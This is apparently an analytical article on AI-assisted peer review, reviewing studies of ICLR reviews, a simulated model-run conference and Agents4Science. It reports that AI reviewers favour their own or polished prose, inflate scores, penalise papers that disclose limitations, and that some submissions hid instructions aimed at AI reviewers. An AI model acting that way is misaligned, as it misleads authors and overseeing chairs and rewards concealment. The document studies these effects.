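| 2 points | 1.5 points | 52% |

Choosing between two abstracts of the same paper may be close to the top row, and choosing between two unrelated papers is more like the bottom row. A bonus of 0.1 could therefore let an abstract win 78% of the choices between abstracts, yet raise a paper's chance of beating a random competitor only from 50% to 52%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 2,000 answers out of ten, and the two models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average.

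A small bonus would also affect authors unevenly, because ICLR's reviewers can't give a 5.1. If they round their impressions to the nearest permitted rating, a bonus of 0.1 would do nothing for a paper at 5.2, which gets a 5 either way, but it would lift a paper at 5.45 to 5.55 and change its rating from 5 to 6. If impressions were spread evenly between 5 and 6, one paper in ten would gain a full point and the others would gain nothing.

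Pombal and colleagues had open models judge whether answers followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. The models favored their own answers significantly more when they compared two answers than when they scored a single answer or checked it against a list of criteria. The researchers suggest that a model can recognize its own answer more easily when it sees another one alongside it. Panickssery and colleagues had likewise found that models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw only one summary, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still tended to rate their own higher.

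Scoring reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Pombal and colleagues had models check medical advice against a list of criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100 beyond its usual leniency. That would be about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. The study compared a model's own text with other models' text, so its figures can't be used to estimate what an author gains by replacing human prose with a model's.

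The abstract experiment also differs from peer review because the models were choosing a paper for a literature review, which depends on relevance as much as quality. Reviewers judge more than wording, but a full AI-written paper also contains much more AI prose than an abstract. Testing whether the preference holds in peer review requires reviews of whole AI-written papers, or of the same paper before and after AI rewriting.

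Some decisions in peer review do resemble a forced choice. An area chair with room for one more paper might ask a model which of two borderline submissions to accept. Reviewers rated both about equally, so s may be small, and even a slight preference for AI prose could decide which one is accepted.

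## ICLR 2024 and 2025: do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Forced choices between abstracts can't show how much AI prose changes a whole paper's score. ICLR's public records allow a more realistic test, because thousands of papers there received both AI-assisted and unaided reviews. Russo and colleagues compared the two kinds of review at ICLR 2024 to see whether AI-assisted reviewers are more generous. Sharma and colleagues added ICLR 2025 and asked whether those reviewers are especially generous to AI-assisted papers, which is the question that matters for the feedback loop.

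### Higher scores for the same papers

Russo and colleagues ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews and counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% chance of being purely human. They then compared scores within each of the 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones, so that differences in quality between papers couldn't distort the result. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than the human ones. The difference was largest for weak papers, at 0.45 points where another human reviewer had given a 1, the lowest possible score.

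Average scores are a little questionable here because ICLR's scale skips some numbers, and a step from 3 to 5 may not mean twice as much as a step from 5 to 6. So Russo and colleagues also fitted a model that uses only the order of the scores. Under this model, when an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper disagree, the AI-assisted one is higher in 53.4% of cases. This tendency is too slight for an author to notice from three or four reviews.

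It is harder to tell whether the higher scores changed any decisions, because each paper goes through the conference only once. Russo and colleagues therefore compared pairs of similar papers. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, they searched for papers with the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores apart from one. For example, a paper with a 5 and a 6 from people and an 8 from an AI-assisted reviewer could be paired with one that got a 5, a 6 and a 3 from people. Among the candidates, they chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. This gave 2,580 pairs. Because the other scores in a pair are identical, a difference in acceptance should come from the one review that differs.

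ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than those with only human reviews. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose matched scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers with only human reviews. Russo and colleagues report the same figures in the published version of October 2025.

The effect on decisions is less certain than the effect on scores. Only 19.6% of the pairs shared a keyword, so the paired papers weren't very alike. By the study's calculation, the borderline result would lose statistical significance if a hidden factor that also affects acceptance made one paper in each pair slightly more likely to get the AI-assisted review, with odds of 52 to 48. A fashionable topic might be such a factor if it attracted both reviewers who use AI and sympathetic area chairs.

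The 4.9-percentage-point effect also looks large relative to the change in scores. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so raising one review's score by 0.14 points raises the mean by about 0.04. In a model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions, that would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 73.6% to about 76%. The margin of error around the 4.9 points runs from roughly 0.5 to 9, so an effect of two or three percentage points also fits the data and seems more plausible.

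Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model may be more generous anyway, or may know too little about the subject to risk recommending rejection. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little about how reviewers used the models. Some may have had a model improve a review they had already written, while others may have pasted in the model's review unchanged. They also did not check which *papers* were AI-assisted, so their result is evidence that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient, which alone gives authors no reason to write like a model.

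### The four averages

Sharma and colleagues classified papers as well as reviews, using word frequencies and the 15% threshold for α. That gives four combinations, with these average scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025 together:

| | AI-assisted review | Human review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted paper | 4.78 | 4.15 | 0.63 |
| Human paper | 5.37 | 5.12 | 0.25 |

AI-assisted reviewers scored human papers 0.25 points higher than unaided reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The interaction effect is the difference, 0.38 points. That would be a substantial bonus on a scale where one point separates "marginally below" from "marginally above" the acceptance threshold.

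But AI-assisted reviewers still rated AI-assisted papers 0.59 points lower than human ones (4.78 against 5.37), while unaided reviewers rated them 0.97 points lower. The interaction, the 0.38-point difference between these gaps, could arise because models score AI prose higher or because people score it lower. Suppose the word "delve" irritates an unaided reviewer, who gives a paper a 4 instead of a 5, while an AI-assisted reviewer doesn't notice the word and gives it a 5. The interaction would be one point, even though neither reviewer rewarded the AI prose and the author would have done better without it.

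Sharma and colleagues next estimated the interaction with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + adjustment for the research area

P is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and 0 otherwise, and R is the same for the review. The product PR is 1 only when both are AI-assisted, so β₃ is the interaction effect. The adjustment for research area is needed because some areas get higher scores than others, with learning theory papers scoring 0.38 points higher than causal reasoning papers. β₃ barely changed after the adjustment, at 0.376 (margin of error from 0.221 to 0.532). It was similar in each year separately, at 0.344 for 2024 and 0.360 for 2025.

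This estimate depends on only 685 AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers, out of 74,414 reviews in the regression. The regression adjusts for the paper's area but not its quality.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

To account for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues looked at the 10,945 papers that had both AI-assisted and unaided reviews. For each paper, they subtracted the average unaided score from the average AI-assisted score. If a paper got a 6 from an AI-assisted reviewer and a 5 and a 6 from unaided ones, the difference is 0.5. Paper quality matters much less in this comparison because it affects both averages.

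The difference averaged 0.340 points for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the 10,540 human ones. The interaction effect shrank to 0.096, about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Its p-value was 0.058 in a one-tailed test, which can detect only favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12.

Sharma and colleagues don't report a margin of error for the 0.096. If we assume that the difference between the two kinds of review has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers, a rough margin for the 405 papers is 1.96 × 1.5/√405, or about 0.15 points either way. The data would then be consistent with no favouritism, but also with a bonus of 0.2 points.

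Reviewers also gave separate marks for presentation, soundness and contribution. If they favoured AI wording, the gap should be largest for presentation. But it was only 0.036 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.080 for soundness, which a taste for AI wording doesn't easily explain.

### How leniency can look like favouritism

Sharma and colleagues explain the remaining gap by leniency towards weak papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to the others, and pay no attention to who wrote it. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak and 30% of human papers are, the average bonus is

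- 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points for AI-assisted papers,
- 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points for human papers.

The data would show an interaction effect of 0.15 even though no reviewer favoured AI text. Comparing reviews of the same paper isn't enough to rule this out. Subtracting one review's score from another's removes the paper's quality, but if leniency depends on quality, the extra points from leniency remain in the difference.

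Both parts of the explanation hold at ICLR. To measure quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's score. Among papers that scored 1 or 3, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the other human reviews, and the gap closed as quality rose. This weakest group included 52% of the AI-assisted papers and 28% of the human papers.

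One possible reason for the leniency is that AI-assisted reviews focus less on originality. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled the sentences of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic. They found that AI-assisted reviews devoted more of their text to summary and less to originality than other reviews did. Many weak papers are sound enough but add little that is new, so a reviewer who hardly considers originality will miss the main reason to reject them. This explanation remains a guess, because Wu and colleagues found only weak links between a review's topics and its score.

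With the actual shares, a bonus of 0.45 for weak papers would produce an interaction of 0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28), or about 0.11. That is enough to explain the 0.096 from the comparison within papers, but far too little to explain the 0.376 from the regression. Most of the 0.376 must have come from other differences between papers, or from chance. For instance, if the AI-assisted papers that happened to get an AI-assisted reviewer were better than those that didn't, their higher quality would show up as favouritism in the regression.

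A direct test is to compare only papers of similar quality. Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison within each quality group:

| Score from the review set aside | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra points for AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 |
| 8 or 10 | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 |

None of the four gaps is statistically significant. Their average, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, is about 0.05, half the gap found before the papers were sorted by quality. This is what one would expect if leniency towards weak papers explained part of the original gap.

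### Is leniency the whole story?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers and don't favour AI-assisted papers. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that the apparent favouritism disappears once paper quality is accounted for. The evidence makes a large bonus for AI-assisted papers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

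The groups in the table are too small to rule it out. Under the same assumption as before, a true bonus of 0.3 points among the 66 papers with a 5 would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The top group has only 29 AI-assisted papers, so its +0.369 may well be noise, but we can't assume the true difference is zero. A single human score is also a crude measure of quality. Many papers with a 5 deserved a 3 or a 6, so the groups are more mixed in quality than their scores suggest.

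One of the study's own analyses does suggest that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, the interaction was about 0.1 for the weakest papers, 0.5 for middling papers and 0.2 for the best, and the middle result was statistically significant. Leniency towards weak papers can't explain that result, because AI-assisted reviewers were barely lenient towards middling papers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge it but give more weight to the comparison within papers, which didn't confirm it. That is reasonable, since the regression still compares different papers. But a small bonus matters most for middling papers, because reviewers' scores haven't already settled whether they will be accepted.

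Sharma and colleagues also cite a regression on accepted papers alone, in which the interaction fell to 0.134 and was no longer significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because acceptance depends on the scores under study. Suppose ICLR accepts every paper with an average score of 6. One paper deserves a 6 and gets it from unaided reviewers. Another deserves a 5 but gets a 6 because AI-assisted reviewers like its prose. Both are accepted with a 6, so comparing accepted papers' scores doesn't reveal the second paper's bonus. Something similar happens in the ICLR data. In the full sample, human reviewers score AI-assisted papers 0.962 points lower than other papers, but among accepted papers the difference is 0.012. The margin of error for the 0.134 estimate also runs from −0.120 to 0.387, which includes the original estimate of 0.376.

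NeurIPS and ICML don't settle the question, because their public records consist almost entirely of accepted papers. The study's main text describes the results there as null, like those for accepted ICLR papers. That is true of NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025, but the appendix gives an interaction of 0.183 (p = 0.031) for NeurIPS 2025. Scores that year varied by only about 0.74 points on a six-point scale, so 0.183 is not trivial. It is one significant result among several tests and may be a fluke, but it doesn't fit the claim that the effect is confined to rejected papers.

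Detection errors probably made the measured interaction too small. The word list reflects older models, so the method misses much newer AI text and counts it as human. Suppose that a fifth of the papers and a quarter of the reviews classed as human were AI-assisted, and that their scores followed the same pattern as those of the detected ones. The measured interaction of 0.096 would then be 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the true one, which would be 0.16. The missed papers might also differ from the detected ones. Authors who leave "delve" and "intricate" in their text are probably less careful than those who edit such words out, so the results for detected papers may not hold for AI-assisted papers in general.

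AI-assisted reviews seem most likely to have given AI-assisted papers a bonus of 0 to 0.2 points in those years. Even 0.2 points wouldn't have made up for the lower scores that AI-assisted papers received, but those lower scores may reflect weaker science rather than the wording.

### When GPT-4o gives the score

An AI-assisted review reflects both the reviewer's judgment and the model's. To isolate the model's, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of them AI-assisted. They gave it each paper's PDF and ICLR's reviewer guidelines, without any hint to be strict or lenient. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because OpenAI might have trained it on the real reviews.

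GPT-4o gave far higher scores than human reviewers did. It rated AI-assisted papers 2.248 points above the human average and human-written papers 1.623 points above it. The difference, an interaction effect of 0.625, is clearly significant and much larger than in the real reviews.

However, GPT-4o hardly distinguished between good and bad papers. Its average rating was between 6 and 7 in nearly every quality group, and such flat scores are enough to create an interaction. Suppose a model gave every paper a 6.5. People gave the AI-assisted papers 4.15 on average and the human ones 5.12, so the model's scores would be higher than theirs by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 for human ones. The interaction would be the difference, 0.97, even though the model treated all papers alike. The measured interaction was smaller, at 0.625, so if people rated the 540 papers much as they rated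 the rest, GPT-4o must have given the AI-assisted papers somewhat lower scores than the human ones.

The results for accepted papers fit this explanation. Human reviewers gave accepted AI-assisted papers about the same scores as other accepted papers, so a model with flat scores should show no interaction there. The gap was close to zero in a sample of 375 accepted ICLR papers (−0.038), and also for NeurIPS (+0.025) and ICML (+0.015).

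Presentation scores are the best remaining evidence that GPT-4o favoured AI-assisted writing. On the four-point scale, its extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was 0.292 for presentation and only 0.097 for soundness. But among accepted papers the presentation gap was −0.001, and a real preference for the writing should have appeared there too.

Sharma and colleagues compare the 0.625 with the 0.096 from real reviews and credit human reviewers with removing about 85% of the difference in generosity. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows which models the reviewers used or how many asked a model for a score. It still suggests that most reviewers weren't just copying a score from something like GPT-4o, since their ratings followed the quality of the papers much more closely.

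GPT-4o is also a poor guide to what reviewers' tools do now, because some newer models can recognize weak papers and so have less room to be lenient towards them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) tested three models on papers from ICLR 2026. The gap between GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers was about half as large as the gap between human reviewers' scores, while the Llama and Qwen models barely separated the two groups. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three recent models rated accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike human reviewers, did not rate papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters.

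Not all models give high scores. Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 3.95 on average and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 4.29, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 7.73 and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave 8.43. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Leniency therefore depends on the model and prompt. A paper's score may depend more on which chatbot a reviewer uses than on any bonus for AI prose that could have gone undetected in the ICLR data.

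### What area chairs did with the scores

Higher scores affect acceptance only if area chairs act on them. Sharma and colleagues checked how often a review agreed with the final decision, counting a rating above 5 as a vote to accept. Human reviews agreed with the decision 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. The difference was larger for papers that another reviewer had rated 5. Among the AI-assisted reviews of those papers that disagreed with the decision, 91.6% were votes to accept a paper that ICLR rejected.

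*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Human scores also predicted acceptance better when only papers with both kinds of review were compared.

Area chairs may have discounted the AI-assisted reviews, or other reviews may have outweighed them. Both possibilities are consistent with the higher acceptance rate that Russo and colleagues found. A reviewer who recommends accepting too many weak papers will often disagree with the final decision but can still get a few of them accepted.

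Nearly half of the ICLR 2025 metareviews were above the threshold for AI text, so area chairs were using models too. Among papers from the same area with the same mean and spread of scores, those with an AI-assisted metareview were more likely to be accepted. The coefficient of 0.214 means that their odds of acceptance were about 24% higher, so a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would instead have had a 55% chance. Raising the mean score by 0.06 points would have had the same effect.

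The margin of error that Sharma and colleagues give for this coefficient, from 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow to be right. With the 19,076 papers ICLR received in the two years, a model of this type can't estimate the effect of a yes-or-no variable more precisely than about ±0.06. The true margin is probably closer to ±0.1. The effect would still be above zero, but known much less precisely than they report.

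The models may not have caused the extra acceptances. Area chairs may instead use a model because they have already decided to accept a paper. An acceptance only requires a summary of favourable reviews, which is easy to hand to a model, whereas a rejection calls for a careful explanation that many would rather write themselves. More lenient area chairs might also use models more. Sharma and colleagues mention both possibilities but can't distinguish between them.

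They tested whether area chairs were just following a model's advice by giving GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and having it accept or reject each one. It accepted 44 (19.1%), while the real area chairs accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44. Its decisions matched 68.9% of those in AI-assisted metareviews and 76.9% of those in human ones. If area chairs had let a model like GPT-4o decide, the AI-assisted metareviews would have had the higher match rate. But GPT-4o had only the reviews, whereas the area chairs could also read the paper and the authors' replies, and some may have used other models.

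The same model was too generous as a reviewer but too strict as an area chair. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this is because it takes the labels on the rating scale literally. ICLR describes an 8 as "accept, good paper", but reviewers reserve it for very good papers. A model that follows the label will give an 8 too readily, and may treat an average of 6 as a weak case for acceptance when many area chairs would accept the paper.

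The regression on metareviews didn't include whether the paper was AI-assisted, so it can't show whether AI-assisted area chairs favour AI-assisted papers, which is the important question about metareviews for the feedback loop.

Sharma and colleagues called ICML's plan to allow reviewers some AI help in 2026 problematic, because lenient AI-assisted reviews could let in more weak AI-assisted papers. Kim and colleagues have since reported that in ICML's randomized trial, the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

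### Evidence from later conferences

The ICLR 2026 scores repeat two of the earlier patterns. According to Emi, papers with more AI text received lower scores, and reviews with more AI text gave higher ones. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives average scores, read from Pangram's chart, of roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. This 0.3 difference is close to the 0.25 that Sharma and colleagues found for human papers, even though Pangram used a different detector and different categories.

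These averages don't measure favouritism. Emi presents the low scores of AI-written papers as the opposite of the finding that models prefer their own writing, but weak science could equally explain them. Plagiarism Today reports that AI reviewers graded AI-written papers more harshly than human-written ones, but it seems to have misread the chart, which shows how all reviewers together rated papers with different amounts of AI text. Testing for an interaction would require the same four averages that Sharma and colleagues calculated, which Emi's post doesn't give. ICLR 2026 would suit this test because it had many more AI-assisted papers than the previous two years.

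Leysen and colleagues controlled for quality by having six AI reviewers rate the same 150 submissions several times, changing only the section in which authors state how they used AI. None of the reviewers rated papers significantly differently when the statement mentioned help with writing than when it said the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work. So AI reviewers don't seem to reward authors for saying that they used AI. The study didn't test whether they reward AI-assisted prose, because the rest of each paper's wording stayed the same.

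## AI as author and reviewer: a simulated conference and a real one

At ICLR, people signed the reviews and made the decisions, and their judgment may have offset any preferences their models had. Two projects removed most of the people from the process. One is a simulated conference in which models write, review and revise the papers. The other is Agents4Science, a real conference held online in October 2025, where AI systems were the lead authors and wrote the first reviews.

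### A conference run by models

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues began with 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. ICLR had accepted 41 of them, more than its usual share, so the human side of the comparison wasn't weak. The simulation then has four steps:

1. A research agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it search tools, produces a new paper on the same topic as each human one. It searches the literature, generates an idea, designs experiments and drafts the paper section by section, using a DeepSeek model.
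2. Three AI reviewers score the paper. A model answers them on the authors' behalf, the reviewers score the paper again, and an AI area chair adds one more score.
3. The average of these seven scores determines whether the paper gets in.
4. A model revises the rejected papers in line with the reviews and resubmits them, for up to six rounds in all.

Li and colleagues print one set of reviews in full. The paper under review is about whether language models make socially biased predictions from tables of data. The reviewers gave it a 6, a 4 and a 5, then a 6 and two 5s after the authors' reply, and the area chair gave it a 5, for an average of 5.14. In their reply, the authors mostly promised revisions and future work. A model's score doesn't always follow from the reasons in its review. The second reviewer's closing comment, for example, refers to "a reduction in the overall rating", but that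 reviewer's score had just gone up from 4 to 5.

A model predicted the results of the research agent's experiments, which were never run. Li and colleagues capped each reported improvement at the size found in the matched human paper, so that the AI papers couldn't win by inventing better numbers. They say that real experiments would have taken too long and that models couldn't carry them out without human help. The second reason is out of date, because *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that ran its own experiments and beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems.

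The predicted results make it hard to say what a correct score would have been. A paper with made-up results is worthless as evidence, however good its idea, so in a sense every acceptance of one was a mistake. But the AI reviewers saw only the text and could not tell that the results were made up. Human reviewers might not have noticed either, since they rarely run an author's code, and Li and colleagues found code releases for only about half of the papers that ICLR accepted in 2024.

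### How far ahead the AI papers were

The December 2026 version of the study used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro as reviewers. On a ten-point scale, the AI papers scored on average 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than the human papers, depending on the reviewer, and their acceptance rate was 9 to 24 percentage points higher, also depending on the reviewer. An earlier run produced a similar gap in scores (6.21 for AI papers against 5.94) and a wider gap in acceptance rates (78% against 49%).

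A quarter-point bonus could lift so many papers above the acceptance threshold because the AI reviewers' scores were close together, much like GPT-4o's scores for real ICLR papers. In the earlier run, the rejected human papers that went on to a second round had averaged 5.66. If they were typical of all the rejected human papers, the accepted ones averaged about 6.2, roughly half a point more. ICLR's reviewers had given the accepted papers in the sample an average of 6.46 and the rejected ones 4.68, a gap of 1.8 points.

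A DeepSeek model wrote the AI papers, but reviewer models from OpenAI and Google also preferred them, so the preference wasn't just a model favouring its own prose. The two papers in each pair share a topic but have different ideas, methods and results, so the reviewers may have preferred the AI papers for their ideas rather than their prose.

To test whether the AI papers were better, Li and colleagues showed 15 of the pairs to 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science, without revealing who had written what. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, although the AI reviewers had scored the AI papers 0.82 points higher.

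The reversal is striking, but the sample is small. The percentages correspond to 17 and 10 out of 30 judgments, with three ties. If the 27 preferences had been coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would have come up about a quarter of the time. Three of the 13 judges also co-wrote the study. Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI paper, so we can't infer from this check how often people would have disagreed with the models about the other pairs.

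To hide clues about authorship, Li and colleagues removed figures, references and appendices from the versions that people read. They suspect that this made the human papers in particular look incomplete, yet people still preferred them more often, which makes the result of the check more convincing. So the AI papers in these pairs were probably not much better than the human ones, and some of their 0.82-point lead was undeserved. How much of the average lead of 0.14 to 0.33 points was undeserved is still unknown.

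### Polishing 40% of a paper

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of style. Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text. This 0.25-point gain is about as large as the AI papers' whole advantage.

Some of the gain could be luck. The polished papers started below 5.94, the average for all the human papers in the earlier run. If their low scores were partly bad luck, a second review would have raised them without any polishing. But the scores rose as the model polished a larger share of the text, which luck wouldn't explain.

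The experiment doesn't rule out the clarity explanation, because no human reviewers scored the papers before and after polishing. It's also unclear how faithfully the model preserved the papers' content, since the tests of polished reviews showed that models asked to improve a text sometimes change its claims.

The size of the gain matters more to an author than the reason for it. If one of a paper's four reviewers simply passes on a model's score, an extra 0.25 points from that reviewer raises the paper's mean score by about 0.06. In Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, that increase lifts a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 55%. If all four reviewers passed on a model's score, the chance would be around 70%. Most conferences allow this kind of polishing, and it takes minutes.

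Li and colleagues also looked for which features of the text influenced the AI reviewers. The AI papers were shorter than the human ones (about 4,600 words against 5,500), repeated fewer words and used longer ones. Across all 200 papers, scores were higher for papers with a more varied vocabulary (a correlation of 0.28) and lower for longer papers (−0.19). These correlations are weak evidence about causes, because the AI papers scored higher overall. Any feature more common in AI papers will therefore correlate with higher scores, even if it had no effect on the reviewers. Even the stronger correlation, with vocabulary, accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores.

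### Papers about limitations and risks

The AI reviewers scored human-written papers about problems, such as bias, security holes or the limits of a method, 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than matched papers, depending on the reviewer. A penalty of that size would be more worrying than a preference for polished prose, because authors can quickly polish their prose but can avoid the penalty only by studying something else or presenting their findings more favorably.

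The review of the paper on biased predictions shows how such a penalty might arise. The paper's purpose was to document a problem, but all three AI reviewers criticized it for not offering a new solution. Human reviewers at machine learning conferences make the same complaint, so a model could have learned it from their reviews.

Li and colleagues then counted words such as "risk", "failure" and "bias" in the abstracts. Human papers with more of these words got lower scores, while AI papers with more of them got higher scores. The AI abstracts stayed upbeat no matter how many of these words they contained. For example, "We present a method that reduces this bias" sounds like an achievement, whereas "Retraining does not remove this bias" does not. This pattern fits the finding by Macharla Vasu and colleagues that AI reviewers reward confident phrasing. The word count is crude, though, because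 the list includes "challenging", "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which machine learning researchers routinely use for other purposes. Li and colleagues treat it only as a rough check.

Li and colleagues' other evidence comes from human papers that the AI reviewers kept rejecting. In the earlier run, the reviewers had accepted every AI paper by the third round but still hadn't accepted 5% of the human papers after six rounds. Li and colleagues looked up the real ICLR reviews of these papers, found scores of around 5, and concluded that the models undervalue work that experts consider valuable. But a 5 at ICLR is just below the acceptance threshold, and ICLR had accepted only one of these papers, so the models' rejections mostly matched the conference's decisions.

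A much larger experiment provides better evidence that AI reviewers punish candour. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11. When they read the corrected versions, they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16, because the authors had disclosed the limitation. Authors who faced such referees would therefore gain almost nothing by being honest, and might do best to leave the limitation out.

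### What revision earned

The simulation also tests what happens when authors adapt to an AI reviewer. After one revision based on the AI reviews, average scores rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for the rejected human papers in the earlier run and from 5.79 to 6.09 for the rejected AI papers.

These gains overstate the benefit of revising. The papers were in the second round because their first scores were low, and some of those scores were low by chance, so the averages would have risen somewhat without any revision. People who compared the AI papers before and after revision found real improvement, but only on 81 of the 174 criticisms that editing the text could have resolved. Editing couldn't have helped with another 56.

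The simulation suggests that revising a draft in response to a chatbot's reviews before submitting it helps authors if the eventual reviewer also relies on a model, and that part of the benefit is a better paper.

### Agents4Science

The simulated conference had no real authors and almost no human judges, but Agents4Science had both. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organized it because most journals and conferences prohibit AI authors, which gives researchers a reason to hide how much their AI tools contributed. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author but could have human co-authors, and the authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each stage.

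Some researchers objected to the idea. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called it "an amusing curiosity" at best and a parody of science at worst, because in his view science depends on human interpretation and critique. The organizers, who weren't proposing to replace other conferences, wanted to see what AI authors and reviewers would do when people could use them openly. They published all the papers and reviews.

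*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, Nature Biotechnology, 2025) reports the conference's results. Agents4Science received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed the other 253 and rated them from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organizers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

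All three models had the same instructions, but they used the scale very differently:

| Reviewer | Average score for the 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. Papers that one model scored higher tended to score higher with another, but one model's scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in another's.

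The organizers had tried to calibrate the AI reviewers by running them on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 and adjusting the instructions until the models' scores correlated as closely as possible with those of human reviewers. However, correlation does not measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A model that gave every paper exactly two points more than the human reviewers did would correlate perfectly with them and still be far too generous.

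Gemini's higher scores affected which papers reached an expert. A paper with a 3 from GPT-5, a 4 from Claude and a 5 from Gemini averages 4.0 and goes through. If Gemini had also given it a 4, the average would have been 3.67 and it would have been eliminated.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts seem to have rated the 79 papers much lower than the models did. Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, on a scale with a maximum of 6. If Gemini scored higher nearly every time, which seems likely, the experts' average can't have been much above 3.3, whereas a paper needed an average of at least 4.0 from the models to pass.

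Gemini's review called a paper on generating human-like text "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert noted that the analysis didn't cover all three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable results. The models did find real mistakes in other papers. One paper's abstract and main text named different genes as its top marker of disease, and another gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. For one paper, a model and the expert independently criticised the study for covering only a simplified case with two overlapping lines at off-peak times.

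The models succeeded here mostly on things that a reader can check within the paper. The experts also raised doubts about what the authors had left out and found some of the research technically correct but uncreative. Agents4Science can't show whether the models also rejected good papers, because no expert saw the 174 that the models scored below 4.0.

A separate program searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as suspicious in 142 of the 253 papers. Some flags were probably false alarms, as some were at ICLR, but many authors evidently hadn't checked what their AI had written. The organizers also caught two papers with hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

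The figures only weakly support Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion that the accepted papers involved more human guidance. Submitters reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at all four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing, for 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Those percentages represent about 59 submissions and 7 acceptances, too few to rule out chance. The shares of papers for which AI did at least half the work at every stage were nearly identical, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

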